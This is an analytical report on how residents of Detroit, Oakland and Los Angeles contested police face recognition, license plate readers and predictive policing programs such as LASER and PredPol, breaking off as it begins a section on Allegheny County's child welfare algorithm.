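Project Green Light is a Detroit police programme that uses high-definition cameras around the city. In 2017 the department added face recognition through a contract with DataWorks Plus. Face recognition software compares a face in an image with a collection of photographs and returns the closest matches. The department's written policy on the technology dates from 2019.

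By then the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition was organising against the programme and had published a critical summary of it through one of its members, the Detroit Community Technology Project. A special issue of *Riverwise*, a local magazine, carried the objection that Detroiters "want to be seen, not watched". Civil rights groups raised the same objection at several council hearings.

The contract came up for renewal on 29 September 2020. Petty told the council that the city was using face recognition against Black residents although "the technology is racially biased and being banned in predominately white cities". Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime "want any and all tools that are possibly available" to bring about justice. The council renewed the contract. In developing their idea of a "legibility trap", Pandey and Saxena argue that the council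 turned a charge of racial injustice into a preference that another preference could outweigh.

Detroit has a Black majority, so many of the victims Tate spoke for probably lived in the same neighbourhoods as the people Petty spoke for. But his argument depends on the software helping the police find the right person. When it leads them to the wrong one, the victim gets no justice either. The council could have asked how often that happened.

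In 2021 the coalition's years of work led the council to pass the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys any new surveillance technology. The law would have stopped the police from signing the 2017 contract on their own. However, it lets the police continue or expand surveillance without the council's approval in "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. The police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council deals with the approval in closed session. Petty, who described being "beyond exhausted" around that time, immediately said that the exception "offers consistent opportunities to negate the policy under repeat extensions".

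The objection is strong because the department that wants the equipment also decides what counts as an emergency, and residents cannot attend the meeting where somebody might challenge that decision. An exception for emergencies is reasonable in itself, since an officer looking for a kidnapped child cannot wait for a hearing.

### Robert Williams and the 2024 settlement

Detroit's rules for using face recognition changed mainly because of a lawsuit. In 2020 the police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after the software wrongly linked him to the crime. At first Williams wanted an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). When he got neither, he went to the ACLU of Michigan.

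In April 2021, Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective responsible for his arrest. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the central claim was that the detective misled the judge who approved the warrant by leaving facts out of the application. Williams's lawyers also argued that the software's result and the photo lineup that followed were both unreliable.

The lineup can make one error look like two pieces of evidence. The software picks out somebody who resembles the person in the picture, and an officer shows that person's photograph to a witness. The witness may well choose it because of the same resemblance, in which case the identification largely repeats the software's match.

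The city settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, officers may not arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or hold a lineup based on one unless independent evidence connects the suspect to the crime. The police must also train officers in the risks of the technology and audit past cases. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the rules as the strictest that any American police department has accepted.

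The department had already tightened its rules during the lawsuit. In August 2023 Chief James White announced new policies after a woman who was eight months pregnant said the police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. White said officers needed evidence beyond face recognition that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to WFIN's *Man gets $300K settlement after wrongful accusation; cops change facial recognition technology*. The ACLU counted three people, all Black, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested after using face recognition.

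The department said in a statement carried by the television station WXYZ that general policies had guided its officers when they arrested Williams, and that it wrote a specific policy afterwards. The ACLU also says the city had no face recognition policy at the time. But the documents Pandey and Saxena studied include a police directive on face recognition from 2019, the year before the arrest. The officers may have run the search before the directive took effect.

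The settlement gave Williams rules that the coalition had not been able to get from the council, but it did not stop the police from using the technology, which was what he wanted most. It also leaves Petty's complaint largely unaddressed. The settlement limits when a match can lead to an arrest, while Petty objected to the city watching its Black residents, whether or not anybody was arrested.

### The Domain Awareness Center

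In 2013 Oakland quietly planned to extend the Domain Awareness Center, a federally funded surveillance network, from the city's port and airport to its streets. The network would have combined licence plate readers, gunfire detectors, face recognition software and more than 700 cameras, including some in schools and public housing. The plan became public around the time that Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. After activists, residents and the ACLU of Northern California objected, the city council confined the centre to the port and airport, according to The Oaklandside (2021), a local news site.

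The council also set up a temporary citizens' committee to write a privacy policy for what remained of the centre, and in January 2016 made it permanent as the Privacy Advisory Commission. The commission has nine volunteer seats, one for each council member and one for the mayor. Its first duties were narrow. According to the commission's own report, it had to review any change to the centre or its policy, after at least 30 days of public comment and with written answers from the agency. With the council's support, the commission also helped draft a general law on surveillance technology, including the rules for its own reviews.

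The commission produced results before that law existed. At its second meeting, a deputy police chief explained in public for the first time how Oakland used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone masts to locate phones. The police had been using them since 2006. The council adopted the commission's draft policy, which required a warrant and a yearly report. The commission also investigated police help with a 2017 immigration raid and uncovered a little-known agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. The council ended the agreement. In 2019 Oakland became the third American city to ban face recognition software, a year before Detroit's council renewed its contract for the technology.

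### Review as a condition of the vote

Oakland's city council passed the surveillance ordinance unanimously in May 2018. In *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018), the council reasoned that the public should debate such technology as early as possible and that governments have long used surveillance to intimidate certain communities. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids the city to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance Approved by City Council* (2018). The ban on these agreements keeps vendors from making secrecy a condition of sale.

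Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out how a proposal proceeds:

1. City staff notify the commission's chair before they seek money for new surveillance technology, or ask an outside body for proposals to share such technology or its data.
2. Staff write an impact report and a use policy, and the commission reviews both at a public meeting.
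3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff may go to the council without one.
4. The council votes. It may approve only after considering the recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are protected.

The impact report must answer many of the questions that Seattle's toolkit teaches residents to ask. Staff have to describe the algorithm, say whether it could make the technology discriminatory, report how the technology has worked elsewhere, and explain why they rejected each alternative. The amendments also ban predictive policing software and most biometric surveillance.

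The 90-day limit prevents the commission from holding up the police by stalling, but it also means that a commission with empty seats or too much work loses its chance to give advice. The council has to hear the commission's advice but can reject it.

Oakland's ordinance also has an exception for "exigent circumstances" that depends on police judgment. But it defines the term as a good-faith belief in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, or an imminent threat to evidence about either. A court could test the department's conduct against that definition. Individuals can bring a case by asking a judge to order the city to comply, as City of Oakland (2017) explained in its report on the draft.

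### The 2021 lawsuit

The commission's own chair, Brian Hofer, was the first to make heavy use of that right. He had been asking since 2019 for records on the licence plate readers mounted on 35 police vehicles. The police told him he would have to file a public records request like anyone else. He did, but they still didn't hand over everything.

In February 2021 Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission recommended that the city council suspend the police department's license plate readers for two years because the police had not produced the annual audits their own policy promised. In May a council committee instead told the police to give the commission the documents. In August the police brought reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that nobody had done audits for the three years before that. The reports showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also acknowledged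 keeping scans for two years, although their policy set a limit of six months.

Hofer sued the city in September, as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice. He asked the court to make the police release the records and destroy the old scans. Secure Justice's *Petition for Writ of Mandate or Prohibition* (2021) rests partly on the ordinance that created the commission and gave it the job of advising the council on surveillance. The police and the city attorney declined to comment. In their reports to the commission, the police had said the readers helped find missing people and led to the arrest of two homicide suspects.

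Joe Devries, the city's chief privacy officer, did not think anyone was trying to obstruct the commission. He thought staff were still learning what they had to bring to it and when, and that their mistakes had created mistrust. That may be true of some departments, but it is a weak explanation in the case of records the chair had requested two years earlier.

The dispute showed that the commission could do little when an agency withheld information. It had no lawyer and no inspector to go through documents, and Devries, its only city employee, had other duties. By comparison, Seattle's privacy programme had 18 staff, three of whom worked full-time on the surveillance ordinance. Two Oakland commissioners privately asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest. Reem Suleiman, a member since 2016, said that none of them had "the bandwidth to investigate and try and track down the facts".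 Hofer concluded that the model could not work without an inspector general, a full-time official with access to the raw data.

The law's force came more from every resident's right to sue than from the commission. The commission's chair had to act as a private citizen to seek what the commission could not get. Pandey and Saxena see the same limit. The dispute in Oakland had shifted from whether officials would listen to whether they would obey the law, and the nine volunteer commissioners, who had no full-time staff, could not make them obey it.

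### The vote on Flock cameras in 2025

The next dispute involved far more cameras. In 2024 the California Highway Patrol, a state agency, hired Flock Safety to install 480 plate readers in Oakland and along nearby highways, and Oakland's police signed a three-year agreement to use the data. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) describes how Flock owns its cameras and sells police forces the right to search what they record, sometimes including data from other cities and states.

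In 2025 the police asked for their own two-year, $2.25 million contract. It would keep about 290 plate readers running, add 40 cameras that operators can point and zoom, and let the police connect private security cameras to Flock's online platform. The commission voted 4–2 against it in October.

More than 35 organisations then signed ACLU of Northern California's *Shut Down Flock Safety's Mass Surveillance Network* (2025), a letter asking the council to follow the commission. The letter overstates some points, such as its claim that the platform would tap into every private camera, when owners would choose whether to connect theirs. Its most serious charge is that other California police agencies shared Oakland's plate data with ICE. According to the letter, audit logs from July 2025 showed this and the city's own investigation confirmed it. Oakland is a sanctuary city, which means its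 police may not help with deportations.

Lieutenant Gabriel Urquiza told a council committee in November that the department had blocked agencies outside California from its Flock data from the start. Both statements could be true, because if another California police force can search Oakland's data, it can pass the results to a federal agent despite the block.

More than 100 people signed up to speak to the committee, most of them against the proposal, and the committee split 2–2. Piedmont Exedra reported that the committee that sets the council's agenda then sent the proposal straight to the full council, although it would normally have gone back to the first committee in amended form.

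On 16 December 2025 the council approved the contract 7–1 after hearing 145 speakers. Urquiza said the cameras had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 29 guns and 32 vehicles since July 2024, and that homicides and carjackings had dropped significantly. At the November meeting he had not said how many crimes the cameras helped to solve. Supporters pointed out that Oakland had 509 officers, while a study for the city recommended 877. Tuan Ngo, an immigrant from Vietnam, said the cameras protected immigrants' businesses and nobody had been deported from Oakland because of them. Councilmember Janani Ramachandran, who called herself a sceptic of Flock, said "we really need this".

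The police figures are useful but hard to interpret. The arrests come to fewer than six a month, and Urquiza did not show how many would have happened without the cameras. Crime may also have fallen for other reasons. Still, a department more than 350 officers short has a stronger case for cameras than a fully staffed one, and the councillors who voted yes acknowledged that the plan was imperfect.

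The opposition did change the terms. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, and Charlene Wang, who had voted yes, proposed further limits on sharing data outside California and five independent audits over the two years. Particle News also lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities and an order to seek competing bids within 18 months. The commission's vote gave opponents an official finding to cite, but it did not bind the council.

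By then Hofer, no longer the chair, had sued again. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that his group asked a court to stop Oakland from using the readers, enforce the public records law and require competitive bidding. The suit alleged that the police had failed to keep out-of-state agencies away from the data, which contradicts what Urquiza told the committee.

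### A contract still unsigned in August 2026

The council's vote only authorised officials to sign the contract, and eight months later the city had not signed it. *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) quotes a local journalist, the Oakland Observer, who had been checking with the police since March. The 40 new cameras and the link to private ones depended on the contract, so neither had gone ahead as of 24 August. The police were probably still using the existing readers through the highway patrol agreement, which runs until 2027.

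Nobody outside the city government seems to know why the expansion has stalled. The Observer mentions speculation that officials are waiting to see what happens in court. If so, Hofer's lawsuit has delayed an expansion that the commission's vote could not stop. But Flock may equally have balked at the terms it had promised the council. Councillors who had called the cameras necessary did not tell the public about the delay.

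The ordinance gave Oakland residents information that people in most cities lack. The annual police reports it requires show that license plate readers captured plates about 638 million times in 2025, roughly 1.75 million times a day, and that dozens of other agencies could request the data.

The commission's handling of that report is less reassuring. Minutes for June in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) show that members voted 5–0 to send the report to the council with a finding that the benefits outweighed the costs. They also backed a change that lets the police share license plate data with the public works department and the city attorney in illegal dumping cases, and asked the police to report next year on whether it had helped. The police said that staff review each data request individually and refuse bulk requests.

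This did not necessarily reverse the October vote, which concerned new cameras and a new contract. But only five commissioners attended, the minimum needed to meet. That evening they adopted the same favourable finding for five other technologies or data systems, four of them without discussion. A month later, their agenda included an allegation that two police intelligence networks had accessed Oakland's Flock data in violation of state law. If the allegation is true, the commission approved the annual report before examining one of the main risks.

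Other cities around San Francisco Bay were restricting or dropping Flock in response to public anger, while many San Francisco officials defended the cameras, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026). Opponents in Oakland could still ask the city council to withdraw its permission before anyone signed a contract. They had one council vote in December and would need five of the eight.

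## Los Angeles: residents' research on predictive policing

Oakland's campaigners won a law that gives the city council a vote on police technology. In Los Angeles, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a volunteer group based in Skid Row, helped defeat a similar proposal in 2017. The coalition wants to abolish policing, and its members think a vote on surveillance mainly lets the police claim public approval. From 2017 they instead researched two predictive policing systems, which use past records to forecast who will commit crimes or where crimes will happen. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had dropped both by the end of April 2020.

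### Operation LASER and PredPol

The department launched Operation LASER in 2011 in Newton, an area of South Los Angeles, and had extended it to 16 of its 21 areas by the end of 2018. The programme received about $900,000 in federal grants. Its name stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, and its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours.

One half of LASER listed people. Crime analysts read arrest reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in when they stop someone. They looked up names in Palantir, software that searches many police databases at once, and gave each person points. The Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general, Mark Smith, set out the rules in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019):

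| Reason for points | Original rule | Rule from 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the past two years |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident in the past two years |
| "Quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 highest scorers in each area became its "chronic offenders", with five to ten others in reserve. Officers received a bulletin with each person's photograph, address and vehicles, and a standard notice that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. The department suggested sending the person a letter, knocking on the door and checking for outstanding warrants. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," Dennis Kato, a deputy chief who did not think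 the system was ideal, told The Intercept (2018). Nobody notified the people who came off the list.

The other half of LASER focused on places. Analysts drew boxes on a map around clusters of gun crime, and officers spent spare time on shift in these "LASER zones" for at least nine months.

PredPol, a commercial program that the department also adopted in 2011, drew its own boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and changed them daily. It used the type, place and time of past crimes and held no information about individuals. Its designers borrowed from models of earthquake aftershocks, in which one event makes others nearby more likely for a while. In Los Angeles it forecast car theft and theft from cars. It marked boxes for each 12-hour period, and officers went to them when they had no calls to answer.

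### How records send police back

Suppose two men are on probation and each has one recent arrest for violence, so both have 10 points. One lives where officers often stop people. The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* found a real case in an old police presentation, in which officers had stopped a man twice in one day on four occasions within six weeks. If the first man were stopped that often and each stop earned a point, he would have 18 points while the second still had 10. He might then make the list, and officers would look for him, stop him again and add more points.

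Accounts differ on whether each stop earned a point. Jamie Garcia, who led the coalition's campaign on predictive policing, told CBS News that every field interview card counted. Department staff told the Inspector General that a contact counted only if a gun was involved, although no document he received defined the term. That would make the loop much narrower. However, the database credited several people with between 20 and 45 contacts, and it is hard to believe that all of them involved guns.

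The loop for places works in a similar way. Suppose Elm Street and Oak Street each have 100 offences a year of a kind that only police discover, such as carrying an illegal knife. Officers find 10 percent of them on ordinary patrol and 20 percent on extra patrol. In the first year, officers happen to record two more offences on Elm Street than on Oak Street. A program then sends extra patrols to whichever street has more recorded offences.

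| Year | Recorded on Elm Street | Recorded on Oak Street | Elm total | Oak total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 32 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 52 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 72 | 40 |

In a hypothetical example, Elm Street and Oak Street are identical, but after four years Elm Street appears to have nearly twice as much crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes this effect in PredPol, where hot spots become hotter and cold spots colder. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that PredPol "predicts not so much crime as policing".

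How much this applied in Los Angeles depends on who created the records. Drivers usually report stolen cars themselves, so extra patrols would add few car thefts to the data, and PredPol's feedback loop for car theft was probably weaker than in the example. The objection applies more to LASER because its points came from stops and arrests. The two systems could also add to each other's data. Officers who visited a PredPol box because of car thefts could stop people there for other reasons, and the cards from those stops went to the analysts who kept the list.

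### The coalition's research

The coalition began in 2011. Hamid Khan, one of its founders, had spent years organising South Asian immigrants and taxi workers. In Khan and Ugarte's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (2023), an interview, Khan says members spent six to eight months asking homeless people, day labourers, undocumented immigrants and young people who had been locked up what it was like to be a suspect. The answers led members away from legal terms such as invasion of privacy. They came to define surveillance as gathering information with the intent to cause harm, a much stronger claim that a police force would reject.

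The coalition first challenged Suspicious Activity Reporting, under which police file intelligence reports on behaviour such as photographing a building. In March 2013 it published the *People's Audit*, which also covered information sharing and predictive policing, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016). It had no access to police files, so it set out the little information that was public, listed what was missing and added residents' views.

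For the predictive policing project, members read articles together and, at first, kept lawyers out. They asked who paid for the programmes, who staffed them, who else worked with the police and what happened to the people affected. Their requests included the proposal that had won the department its federal grant. Khan told newcomers that an algorithm is like a milkshake maker, because people throw things in, something else comes out, and everybody forgets the ingredients.

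The coalition sued the city in early 2018 after a May 2017 records request produced nothing useful, as Government Technology's *Activists File Lawsuit Over LAPD's Predictive Policing Program* recounts. The police then began to release documents, including the October 2017 checklist with the new point rules and the instruction to keep at least a dozen people on each list. The coalition gave the checklist to journalists and, in May 2018, published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which combined the documents with focus groups and a survey of 300 residents.

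In the survey, 76 percent said that police never stopped them, while 2 percent reported 11 to 30 or more stops a week. That 2 percent was about six people, too few to show how common such frequent stops are. The coalition surveyed people of different neighbourhoods, races, ages and genders, but that does not make them a random sample. In the focus groups, one resident compared being asked about seeing police to being asked "how many times do I see a bird in the day". Another said of officers, "They already know your name and who you are hanging out with."

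The strongest evidence in the report was the police department's own instruction to find at least 12 people in every area, regardless of how many dangerous people lived there. A sceptic would find this harder to dismiss than six survey answers.

### The Inspector General's review

The coalition asked for an official review, although in its report it sought abolition rather than better oversight. In July 2018 the Police Commission, a five-member civilian board, held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the coalition and the ACLU of Southern California spoke. In August, following the coalition's request, the commission ordered Smith to examine the programmes, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. His report came out in March 2019.

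The LASER database held 637 people, 233 of them active. Of the active group, 84 percent were Latino or Black. Smith found this roughly similar to arrests for violent crime from 2012 to 2018, 83 percent of which were of Latino or Black people. The comparison is reasonable for a programme about violence, especially since many such arrests begin with a victim's complaint, but it compares one set of police decisions with another. Black people make up less than a tenth of the city's residents but were 31 percent of the active list. The coalition later wrote in the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* that nearly half the people targeted were Black. That figure may cover a different group, since the department kept lists for years before it built the database in 2017.

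Press reports also repeated that almost half of the listed people had no more than one arrest for violent crime. The figure is 44 percent, and it covers only the 255 people, active and inactive, whose records included a breakdown of their points. Someone with zero points for violence may still have older arrests for violent crime, because the 2017 rule counted only arrests in the past two years. The result is still damaging for a programme meant to find the most violent people in each area.

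Smith's visits to eight police areas showed why the lists were so uneven:

- Five areas chose some people on informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all.
- Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.
- Four areas sent letters telling people that police had singled them out, while the other four sent none.
- One area told officers to contact the listed people daily, and two did nothing further about them.

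One police document told officers that stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations". Smith recommended replacing this with a requirement that every stop have a legal basis.

He also found that the programme led to little or no contact between officers and most of the people listed. Officers failed to find the person in about 70 percent of recorded attempts to make contact, including parole and probation checks. Only one complaint and one minor use of force appeared to result from a listing. These findings are evidence against the claim that officers constantly pursued the people listed, but the records were poor, and Smith could not tell whether LASER was the reason for about half of the entries.

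The most serious charge in the coalition's essay is that police killed six men and boys in or around LASER zones in six months of 2016. Smith looked only for force against the 637 people in the database, so his review would have missed the death of anyone who wasn't in it. But analysts drew the zones where gun violence was worst, so police shootings would probably be more common there even without LASER. Garcia criticised the review for ignoring the harm to targeted people and leaving out the community's part in requesting the review.

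From 2017 to 2018, violent offences fell by 5 percent inside the LASER zones and by 4 percent outside them. In seven areas the zones did better than the rest of the area, and in six they did the same or worse. The department measured patrols in hours a police vehicle spent in a zone, which it called "dosage". Just over half of these hours came from vehicles that were not in service. Three zones contained police buildings, so cars parked there counted as patrols.

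Smith could not measure PredPol's effect. One of the department's two tracking systems recorded 3,877 hours of PredPol patrols in an area where the other recorded 901. In another area, the first system recorded 9 hours and the second recorded 373. He counted 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019, and about three-quarters lasted less than a minute.

### The developers' field trial

The evidence for PredPol was better than these figures suggest. A randomised field trial in three areas of Los Angeles and two districts of Kent, England, compared the algorithm's forecasts with those of human crime analysts. Crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places the algorithm chose than in those the analysts chose. Patrols in the algorithm's places cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction in the analysts' places. A follow-up study found no significant difference in the share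 of arrests that involved minorities.

Jeff Brantingham, an anthropology professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), co-created PredPol and evaluated it in a randomized trial. Graduate students there wrote to the commission in April 2019 that the research could not be objective, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. They also said the LAPD had paid him. A financial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the trial, but it does not account for the result, because random assignment prevents researchers from giving their own product the easier days or places.

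The trial and the review are also compatible, because researchers measured what patrols could achieve under test conditions, while Smith found that in ordinary use, officers mostly drove past.

The follow-up on arrests only tested whether arrests under the algorithm differed from those under human analysts, a narrower question than the coalition's. If both sent patrols to the same neighbourhoods, the comparison could show no difference while the algorithm preserved any bias in the analysts' choices.

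Michel Moore, the police chief, told the commission that the programmes had produced the lowest crime rates in years and that the algorithms did not use race. The Inspector General had cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about crime from the statistics. Moore was right about race, but he left out gang membership and parole, which earned people points and were common in the same communities. At the March hearing, he said he believed that "data-driven strategies improve policing". The trial gives some support for that belief on car crime. The evidence for LASER came only from its consultants' studies of one area, where homicides fell from 36 to 16 in a year, but a single area's annual count can change that much for many reasons.

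### LASER closes in 2019

Soon after the July 2018 meeting, the department began to give up LASER by telling its areas to stop entering people in the database. It did not announce this, and Garcia learned of it only from Smith's report in March 2019. On 5 April Moore told the commission that officers would no longer use the bulletins. At the 9 April meeting, commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department would not also suspend its location tools until it had evaluated them. The department ended LASER the next day.

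The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) quotes the department's spokesman as saying of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back." That explanation fits Smith's findings, but he had recommended written rules, training, and a way for people to learn that they were listed and appeal, not the closure of LASER. The department's decision to go further suggests that opposition mattered as well as bad data. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith said that the programmes had eroded public trust and thanked the residents who had raised concerns. Police Magazine, a trade publication, described Moore as "bowing to criticism" in the audit and from privacy groups.

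The coalition therefore has a strong claim to much of the credit. It had obtained the rules, published them and asked for the review that gave the department its reason for the decision. The department had also spent almost all of its federal grants by September 2018, which may have made the decision easier, though no official gave that as a reason.

### PredPol goes in 2020

In a memo of 15 April 2020, Moore ended the use of PredPol immediately, citing the city's financial crisis, the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

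Yet the Inspector General had reported the year before that the department was getting PredPol free. Both statements could be true if the free arrangement was about to end, as the memo's reference to new contracts suggests. Khan rejected the official reason and told BuzzFeed News that "this was clearly the community rising up". Techdirt's *LAPD's Failed Predictive Policing Program The Latest COVID-19 Victim* (2020) argued instead that neither activists nor oversight had ended the program.

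The budget probably explains why PredPol ended that month, but not why Moore so readily gave up a program he had defended a year earlier. A force of about 9,000 people could have found a few hundred thousand dollars for a program it considered essential. In the meantime, 450 academics had signed a letter, organised by the coalition, that rejected the thinking behind the algorithm, and the department still could not show that the program reduced crime. The campaign's most likely contribution was to make PredPol easy to cut, which is much less than Khan claims.

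### The Algorithmic Ecology

In 2020 the coalition and Free Radicals, a group that began with disillusioned science students, published the Algorithmic Ecology, a tool for mapping the people, institutions and ideas around an algorithm. It came out of their work against PredPol. They printed it as a zine, a small home-made magazine, with questions on each page and a blank map on the back. Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines* lists some of the questions, including who created the algorithm, who benefits from it and what ideologies it upholds.

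An organiser can start with the people an algorithm affects and work outwards. For PredPol, these are the residents of the blocks inside the red boxes, some of whom took part in the coalition's focus groups. Next come those who run the system day to day: the company that sells the software, the department that supplies crime reports, and the patrol officers who visit the boxes. Most campaigns would stop here and make demands of the department or the company.

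The map also includes the institutions that gave the system money or credibility. A federal grant scheme supported the department's predictive policing. UCLA employed the professor who had helped to create PredPol and had published research in its favour. According to Black Agenda Report, the coalition traced a wider set of institutions that inform police work for its 2021 report *Automating Banishment*, including property developers, advocacy nonprofits and the military.

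The outermost part of the map shows the ideas that make the system seem sensible, such as that crime spreads through a neighbourhood like aftershocks from an earthquake, and that police records show where crime happens rather than where police have looked. The coalition also lists racism and the drive to profit from land, a political judgment that a city official would be unlikely to share.

The system map in Seattle's toolkit is meant to help residents understand a technology before they question officials, while the Algorithmic Ecology helps organisers find other places to apply pressure. In PredPol's case, one of those places was the university, which students and academics could challenge without waiting for a police hearing. The Algorithmic Ecology's weakness is that every connection looks equally important. For example, a line from the department to a property developer does not show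 whether the developer influenced any patrols.

The tool appeared too late to have much effect on either programme, and it mostly records what the campaign had already learned. Groups have since used it to map Palantir, bail reform and gang databases, according to Oulmane's *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*. There is no account of a later campaign winning anything because of it.

### Abolition or regulation

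The coalition argued against reform in *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* (2020). It calls surveillance ordinances, including those that require a council vote, "surveillance bureaucracy." It argues that under such laws police write the documents and set the agenda, opponents spend their time on comments, and officials can later say that the community agreed. The coalition prefers outright bans.

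In 2015 the coalition used records requests to obtain emails in which an ACLU official sent a draft surveillance law to an LAPD deputy chief and invited suggestions. The coalition and its allies got the Los Angeles proposal withdrawn in 2017, then campaigned against SB 1186, a similar California bill, which failed. The ACLU had promised that the bill would give residents "a seat at the table", but the coalition objected that the police had seen the ACLU's draft before the people under surveillance did.

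Defenders of regulation can point to what happened in Los Angeles without it. The coalition had to sue to get the LASER rules, and the department suspended the list for seven months without telling anyone. A law like Oakland's would have required a public report on both programmes every year. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, told CBS News that the real lesson of the audit was to involve affected people before choosing the next technology. Regulation can also lead to a ban, as in Oakland, which amended its surveillance ordinance to outlaw predictive policing software.

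The coalition also cites emails it obtained in which Brian Hofer, the former chair of Oakland's privacy commission, privately told the LAPD that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under the kind of law he was proposing. If he was right, a vote under such a law is unlikely to block a police chief's proposal.

The coalition also distrusts the Policing Project, the New York University group that later audited Seattle's cameras, because it accepts money from companies that sell police technology. The group criticized the cameras in its audit despite this funding, but the mayor expanded the network anyway. That roughly fits the coalition's view of oversight, in which even a critical report becomes a step toward approval.

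Better evidence would not settle the dispute. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024), a study of a crime prediction algorithm in Chicago, describes how people used the same finding of biased enforcement in conflicting ways. Some wanted to allocate patrols more fairly or strengthen existing policing, while others rejected such tools or argued for abolition. In Los Angeles, Smith saw the uneven lists as a reason to write better rules, while Garcia saw them as proof that the department should never bring the programme back.

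The coalition's victory over LASER complicates its position, because its members used a public records law, a commission hearing and an official review, which are all forms of oversight. They used these to expose and stop a system, but refused to take part in a process that could approve one. This worked against LASER partly because an inspector general had access to the database.

### The successor programmes

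More than two dozen people worked on the coalition's 2021 report over 15 months, according to WRAP's *Los Angeles, CA. AUTOMATING BANISHMENT* (2021). The report argued that the department had replaced its old programmes rather than ended them. In April 2020, the month it dropped PredPol, the department announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, a programme intended to "implement systems that measure results, improve efficiency, and provide overall accountability". PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". *Reporting on the long shadow of the LAPD's data-driven policing programs*, a reporter's account published by the Center for Health Journalism, also calls the coalition's victory "short-lived".

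The department had never promised to stop using data. When it closed LASER, it said it would keep looking for data tools, and Moore planned to go on tracking people on parole and people recently released from jail. The coalition is right to that extent, but there is less evidence of a full return. Its essay does not describe a new points system or a new list of a dozen names per area, the parts of LASER that did most to single people out. Looking for crime patterns on a map does not by itself show a return, because most police forces did that before PredPol existed.

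The debate has since moved to licence plate readers. On 11 July 2026 the department announced that it had stopped working with Flock Safety, whose cameras were also disputed in Oakland. Three days later the Police Commission suspended the deployment of Flock's readers pending more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). By 23 July the department was negotiating a new contract, and *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026) explained how residents could comment.

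In August, the coalition attended the commission's meetings to accuse the police of lying about the readers. It also held a session on how to file a records request and began extending its campaign to real-time crime centres like Seattle's.

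## Allegheny County: parents and a child welfare risk score

Staff on the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and still use it to help decide which families to investigate. The county published the method behind this child welfare algorithm, hired outsiders to evaluate it and put their reports online, whereas the Los Angeles police released the rules of their points system only after residents sued. Researchers have asked parents and caseworkers what they think of such tools, and most of those who were free to question whether the tools should be used at all opposed them.

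Child welfare investigations can be frightening even when they find nothing, and they are common. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that about 37 percent of American children go through one before they turn 18.

### From a phone call to a score

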